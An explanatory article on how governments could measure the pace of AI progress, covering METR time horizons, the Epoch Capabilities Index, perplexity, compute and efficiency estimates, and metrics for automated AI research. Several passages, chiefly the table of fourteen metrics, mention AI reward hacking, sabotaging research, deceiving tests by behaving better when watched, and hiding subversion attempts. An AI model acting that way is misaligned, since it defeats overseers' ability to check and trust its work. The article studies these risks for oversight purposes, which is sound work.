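# How governments could use baselines for AI progress to decide when to slow or speed development

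## Why governments would want a baseline for AI progress

A government can restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI), promote it, or leave it alone. Restraint could mean limiting the size of the systems companies build, or requiring them to wait between successive systems. Promotion could mean funding research, supplying electricity to data centres, or helping hospitals use existing AI systems. Each choice, including doing nothing, rests on a belief about the speed of progress. A legislator who wants a slowdown thinks that progress is outrunning the work of making AI safe. One who wants subsidies thinks that progress would otherwise come too slowly, or reach a rival country first. One who would leave things alone thinks that the current pace is tolerable, but that position is hard to defend without knowing how fast AI is progressing.

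A baseline for AI progress is an attempt to put expectations about its pace into numbers. It combines measurements of progress so far with a projection of how progress would continue if policy and conditions stayed the same. That assumption is nearly always wrong in detail, since companies change their spending and governments change their rules, but without it nobody can say what "faster than expected" means.

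### Terms

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, describes them as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do many kinds of task, such as summarising text or writing computer code. Developers train such a system, or model, by running examples through a network of artificial neurons and adjusting the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because newer models replace older ones at the frontier, a rule about frontier models will cover different systems next year, while a rule about models above some fixed size will not adjust to that change.

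Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. People also use the word for the chips, or for the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The difference matters in law because a limit on total operations restricts the size of a job, however fast the chips are.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare successive models. Benchmarks supply much of the data on what AI can do. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Rising scores are evidence of progress on the benchmark, but inferring a risk from them requires a separate argument.

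AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. It can be partial, as when a model writes the code for an experiment that a person designed. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones in turn. It is "full" when no human takes part.

If AI capability *A*, measured on some scale, grows at rate *g*, then d*A*/d*t* = *gA*. When *g* is constant, capability doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years and is easy to project. But if better AI makes AI research faster, *g* rises along with *A*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a projection based on the early doublings falls further and further behind. This may not happen, since shortages of data or energy could hold *g* down or reduce it. Governments therefore have a very wide range of outcomes to plan for. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress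 up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Three uses of a baseline

The simplest use of a baseline is to forecast what AI will be able to do. Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and that this length doubles every seven months. In two years, they could complete tasks of about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. If the length doubled every four months instead, they could complete tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of work. A law that takes two years to pass would have to cover much more capable systems in the second case.

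A baseline also lets a government notice a departure from trend. Under the seven-month assumption, the reading after one year should be about 26 hours. If it is 64 hours instead, either progress has sped up or something is wrong with the test, and officials have a reason to find out which. Without a recorded projection, they would see only that the reading had risen, as it has every year.

The hardest use of a baseline is judging afterwards whether a policy changed anything. Suppose a government imposes a limit at the start of the year, and twelve months later the reading is 16 hours. On the old trend, AI would have reached 16 hours after seven months and 26 hours after twelve, so the limit appears to have delayed progress by five months. But nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the limit, so the baseline's 26 hours has to stand in for it. A shortage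 of chips in the same year could produce the same reading and make a useless limit look effective. Similarly, people tend to credit a subsidy for a boom that was already under way when the subsidy started.

A forecaster wants to refit the trend whenever new data arrive, but an evaluator needs the projection made before the policy began, because refitting the trend to later data builds the policy's effect into the baseline and hides it. Ideally the projection should date from before the policy became public knowledge, in case companies rushed to act before it took effect. A government that wants to both forecast and evaluate has to publish dated projections and keep the old ones.

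### Acting too early and acting too late

Speed also affects when a government can usefully act. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is young, a society could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A baseline might shorten the early period of ignorance. But Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and preferred decisions that a government could later correct, which seems a fair warning against expecting a projection to settle the matter.

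Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In Collingridge's account, the difficulty of acting late comes mostly from entrenchment, which takes years. With AI, the harm may also arrive before the evidence does. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), raised the possibility of a sudden leap in capability that makes mitigation impossible. It mentioned early-warning systems, in which new evidence of a risk triggers a specific protective measure, as a partial solution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) brought the same dilemma into the debate over state law.

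*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against requiring too much evidence before regulating. It cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for better evidence served to delay regulation and protect an industry. It proposes that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and lists 15 regulatory goals of that kind. This eases the dilemma somewhat, because policy can increase the supply of evidence, but a government can gather data for years and still not know what reading would justify a restriction.

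Governments may also have limited time to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what would leave them unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He starts from a regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold, which weakens as developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, or between 9 and 3,600 over two years. At the low end, a threshold set today might work for a while with adjustments, but at the high end, small, unmonitored clusters of chips could soon do what now takes a large data centre.

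Barnett thinks it may be impossible to tell when governments will pass the point of no return, so he recommends caution. Even someone who doubts his proposed regime or his view of the danger can take the spread in those estimates seriously, because it means governments do not know how long one of their main options will remain available.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The idea that governments should measure AI progress themselves predates the current debate about slowing down. Jess Whittlestone, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in detail in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Clark had complained that AI lacked an agreed unit like horsepower. Without horsepower,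 he said, a car company could advertise its engine in "foxpower" and a competitor could answer in "flypower".

Whittlestone and Clark began with cases where AI had surprised governments. Facial recognition, doctored video and biased software had all spread before governments could examine them, although the techniques had been in development for well over a decade. Governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic figures to plan roads, but for AI they only convened experts now and then, which was too slow. The paper distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to detect changes. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark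 wanted results like these to be produced continuously.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track AI systems already in use, for bias and other harms, and to follow research through publication counts and benchmark results. They also wanted assessments of how mature AI was in particular commercial and military fields. If tools for cyberattack were improving faster than tools for defence, for example, a government could spend more on cyber defence. Some of the most useful data would be on inputs. Whittlestone and Clark argued that growth in compute, data and funding can give earlier warning than test scores, because a developer has to assemble these resources before the capability exists. They compared this to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of components on a chip, which had let policymakers plan around computing power that nobody had yet built. Total compute may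 be predictable, but the harm comes from particular capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues report sometimes emerge unpredictably.

The paper also predicts what would happen if governments did not adopt the proposal. Companies would exploit the lack of oversight to release technology whose harms fell on others. The gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen until a release surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Private interests would also create their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial needs.

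Whittlestone and Clark limited their proposal to governments testing what any customer could buy, with no privileged access to what companies kept internal. That limit now looks serious. Such testing suits the study of facial recognition but not of AI research automation, most of which happens inside the companies, sometimes with unreleased models.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. They argue that automating AI research may push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it,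 and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though by a rough count that Mowshowitz passes on, the signatories made up about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's. In September Anthropic's chief executive called outright for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and by the end of November both companies had proposed limits of their own (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). President Trump has opposed a slowdown throughout. In September he replied, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces his refusal to the contest with China. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist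 regulation" and anything that would "stifle" AI, though he said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). His administration has accepted some checks, agreeing dates with six companies on 3 December for internal controls and outside auditors, but those milestones concern how models behave, not the rate of progress (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

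Both positions depend on a pace that nobody has measured well. Trump's depends on how fast American companies are moving relative to Chinese ones. Amodei's depends on his statement that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. The available figures conflict on this point. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its latest models on a new and steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Anthropic knows more about its own models than outsiders do, but it also has a stake in the argument. If the acceleration began only that summer, August may have been too soon for Epoch's benchmarking to show it.

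## Measuring what AI systems can do over time

A baseline requires a measure that is comparable between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Ordinary test scores rarely are, because a test hard enough to challenge the later model would have given the earlier one a score near zero, and a test that suited the earlier model would now give every frontier model nearly full marks. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by rating tasks in hours of human work, combining many tests into one scale, and measuring how well a model predicts text.

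### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can run unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

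METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. METR then gives a model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Reviewers check the results for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing the work.

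Each task now has a length and a success rate, and METR fits a curve through them. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is another way of writing the logistic regression on the logarithm of task length that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 1. The model then succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, a third of 16-hour tasks and two thirds of 4-hour tasks. It reaches 80% at 2 hours, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

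A 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

The table gives METR's measurements for models that were at or near the frontier. The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

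| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

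The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To place a model on the scale, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Timothy B. Lee quotes a warning from METR's David Rein that people should take the organisation literally when it calls this measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

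METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, but it is third-hand, taken from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. Faisal's article also puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The human completion times for the added tasks are estimates, and good timings will be hard to get because a single attempt would take a professional a week or more. The new suite can therefore measure longer time horizons, but probably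 less precisely.

The human times are a weak point even for short tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they rest on a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much such errors could matter. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

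The doubling time is more reliable because an error that changes all task lengths by the same factor cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule it out. Still, officials can trust the growth rate more than any particular horizon if they measure it over several years. Over shorter periods the noise dominates. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and is clearly better.

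A government that adopted the time horizon would also have to deal with revisions and gaps. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. METR skips some releases (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no estimate by the summer of 2026) and publishes horizons only for models already public.

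### Saturation

METR's ceiling is an example of saturation, which happens when the best models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer tell them apart. A test can saturate within months. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a small game-like environment without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. When the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, its paper reported a score of about 0.5% for the best frontier model. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

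That figure depends on how the model took the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, which erase that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models compete on equal terms. A government that had chosen ARC-AGI-3 for its baseline would have had to decide which score to plot. The test has almost no room left to measure progress if the score is 99.9%, but it may stay useful a little longer if the score is 62.7%.

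### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One answer to saturation is to keep adding harder tests and link them to the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a model from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the AI version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. Every AI model gets a capability *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

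1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

In a simple example, two AI models take two benchmarks, and both slopes are set to 1. The older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, and the newer model scores 88% and 50%. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the older model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50%. A score of 88% corresponds to a capability 2 above the difficulty, so the newer model's capability is 2. The newer model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. The older model's score on the hard benchmark is a check on these values, because a model with capability 0 should score 12% on a benchmark with difficulty 2, as it did.

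Suppose a third model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%. Its capability must be 4. There is no need to run it on the easy benchmark, where it would score about 98%, because that result would add very little information. The ECI can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

The formula also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. With a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but it raises a score of 98% only to a little over 99%, a change that a few badly written questions could produce. The ECI can measure capability beyond an old benchmark's ceiling, but only if it includes some tests that are hard for the newest models.

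The index's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model that scores 160 is not 14% more capable than one that scores 140. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports top scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record has probably risen since then. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, a group that included the two at the top of the index.

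The computer estimates everything together, so new results can change old scores. Astra's score is 167 in another of Epoch's tables. The revisions are small, but they are another reason for a government to keep dated copies of its baseline.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee splits the ECI by subject and gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Which model scores higher overall depends on how many mathematics and software engineering benchmarks Epoch includes. If companies focus their training on the skills that benchmarks test, the ECI will rise faster than ability in general.

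In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra would mean a horizon about nine times as long. But Naam thinks such conversions greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

### Perplexity

Both the time horizon and the ECI require people to keep inventing tasks. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which needs no tasks. He also published some of OpenAI's own perplexity results.

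Companies build a language model in stages. The longest, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a huge body of text. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that they kept out of the training data and look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

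log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

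OpenAI's real figures fall in the same range. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. He expects more such capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI measured these values on its internal computer code, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes, so they mainly show how well the models predict code.

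Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because he thinks that new capabilities mainly come from better pretraining, and that later stages of training draw out capabilities the model already has. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but researchers can compute perplexity on the same text for GPT-3.5 and for future models. Perplexity would also reflect better pretraining methods, whether people or AI systems devised them. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of such methods as early as 2027, and he wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

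He acknowledges four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Companies use different training data and test text, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, since real text is never fully predictable.

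The blindness to reasoning is, to my mind, the most serious for a baseline.

Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity readings hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. OpenAI's models learned to reason between 2023 and late 2025, but a government that tracked only perplexity would have concluded that the company had made no progress.

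Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge the size of any improvement. If the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes a fifth. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a flattening curve could look like a slowdown even if the models were improving as fast as before.

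Comparisons between companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This worked because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens the same way. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested bits per byte, which spreads the prediction error over the bytes of the original text, so differences in how companies divide it into tokens no longer matter. Companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

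Mowshowitz also doubts how much of the link between perplexity and capability is causal. OpenAI's models got better at mathematics as their perplexity fell, but nearly everything about them was improving at the time. OpenAI has published only its own measurements, on a small amount of text, so the thresholds Pachocki describes are so far a pattern he noticed afterwards.

### What a minister could conclude

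All of these measures show large gains during 2026, so a minister can be fairly confident that frontier AI is still advancing. It is much harder to tell from them whether AI can be relied on at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong found that on real tasks from Epoch's own work, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

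The best evidence on real work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high.

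Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. But Naam also argues that real-world progress has been much slower than METR's trend, which seems at odds with OpenAI's success rates doubling in seven months. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two bands of tasks suggests how both could be right. The 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour in March to more than two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved. If the pattern is real, though, AI at OpenAI can sometimes complete much longer tasks than before, but the tasks it completes dependably are only slightly longer. A minister would then see fast or slow progress depending on which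 success rate officials had chosen.

None of the three measures shows how dangerous a model is. GPT-6 Astra scored only four ECI points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Business Standard reports that it was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in OpenAI's safety framework, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. Identifying that ability required tests of the particular skill, since a four-point rise could not reveal it. The risk also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. A minister can treat a jump in a general measure as a reason to run such tests again.

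Time horizons do not directly measure AI's economic effect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. To estimate effects on employment or output, a finance ministry would need figures on which firms use AI, for what work, and how much checking and correcting their staff still have to do.

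## Measuring what drives progress: compute, spending and automated research

Time horizons and the ECI measure models that already exist. Inputs such as chips and research staff can give earlier warning, as Whittlestone and Clark argued, because a company needs them before it can build the next model.

Inputs can also be a misleading measure of progress. A company's spending may double because chips became more expensive or because managers wasted the money. Overlooking progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. If researchers learn to get the same capability from a third of the compute, a chart of compute will not show the improvement, but the next model trained on the same chips will be much better. A baseline for inputs therefore needs separate series for compute and for how efficiently developers use it.

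### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. A model trained with four times its predecessor's compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute, because matching it with the old methods would take twelve times the predecessor's training compute.

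The paper, by nine economists, collects the published growth estimates. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, but companies have disclosed little since 2024, so the recent trend is uncertain. Estimates for efficiency vary much more. One estimate of the gain in pretraining is 3 times a year, and two that cover the whole training process are 3.5 and 10. Another estimate for pretraining is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier ones. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, also about 2.5 a year. Barnett's range, mentioned earlier, went up to 60.

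The table multiplies some of these estimates.

| | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ×4 | ×2.5 | ×10 | ×100 |
| Middle | ×4.5 | ×3 | ×13.5 | about ×180 |
| High | ×5 | ×10 | ×50 | ×2,500 |

Most of the spread comes from efficiency, the factor that nobody outside the companies can observe directly. Models' ECI scores provide a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. At that rate, the low row would mean a rise of 15 points a year and the high row about 25. The top score rose by 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which fits the low row better. But the 15-point estimate depends on outsiders' guesses about how much compute each model used.

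The multiplication also treats compute and efficiency as independent, and they may not be. Researchers estimate efficiency by working out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and crediting the rest to algorithms, though better training data may explain a good part of it. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

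If most algorithmic progress is like that, a limit on training compute would also slow efficiency gains, and would hold back AI more than the table implies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because their employers kept building larger models. Under a limit, they might look for methods suited to small models. Data from a period of constant growth in compute can't show which explanation is right.

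### Research effort

Improving algorithms takes both people and compute. The compute is used to run experiments and, increasingly, AI agents that write code and carry out the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of these inputs into a single growth rate for research effort, weighting each input by its share of spending.

Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. There are almost no such figures for AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without the starting share, nobody can tell whether the current share is large or still small.

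Epoch also estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. A government that recorded only the size of the largest training runs would miss most of the compute that produces new methods.

### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to show how far companies have automated AI research, whether progress is speeding up as a result, and whether people can still oversee the work.

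| Metric | What it captures | Who could report it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Companies, outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research and may leak into training data |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | What people still add | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
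| 3. Staged sabotage by an AI | How often a company's checks catch it | Companies | An AI that sabotages on instruction might never do so unprompted |
| 4. Tests for deception and cheating | How closely AI needs watching | Companies, outside testers | Models can recognise a test and behave better |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed score | Algorithmic efficiency | Companies, outside researchers | Better data or larger scale can look like better algorithms |
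| 6. Staff surveys | Productivity gains, team by team | Companies | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on its judgement | Companies, in confidence to governments | Staff may play down AI's role |
| 8. Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing work to reviewing it | Companies | Time use also shifts when priorities change |
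| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | What slips past human review | Companies | Nobody can count defects that nobody finds |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert real work | How much oversight a company needs | Companies, in confidence to governments | An AI may hide its attempts |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Companies, outsiders using public profiles | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human task |
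| 12. Division of compute between activities | A shift towards running AI researchers | Companies in confidence, outsiders roughly | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Machines taking over from people | Companies, in confidence to governments | The share also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Formal limits on its autonomy | Companies | Managers may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

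Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. If compute takes a growing share of research spending (metric 13), the division of compute (metric 12) can show whether the money went to AI researchers or to a larger training run. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increase, the two trends together give a regulator a reason for concern that neither gives alone.

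Many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened, although inputs were supposed to give early warning. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which the metrics would fail badly. A company could automate nearly all its research tasks but gain little speed because people still had to choose the research direction. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could accelerate sharply while the metrics barely moved.

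The figures would come mostly from the companies, which might understate automation to avoid regulation. How they divide their compute is among the most commercially sensitive figures, and outsiders would still need a way to verify it. Compute's share of spending is less sensitive, and companies can calculate it from their existing accounts, so it seems a practical first request.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

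In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

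*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because Claude was grading its own contribution, someone outside the company would have to regrade a sample before a government could rely on the result.

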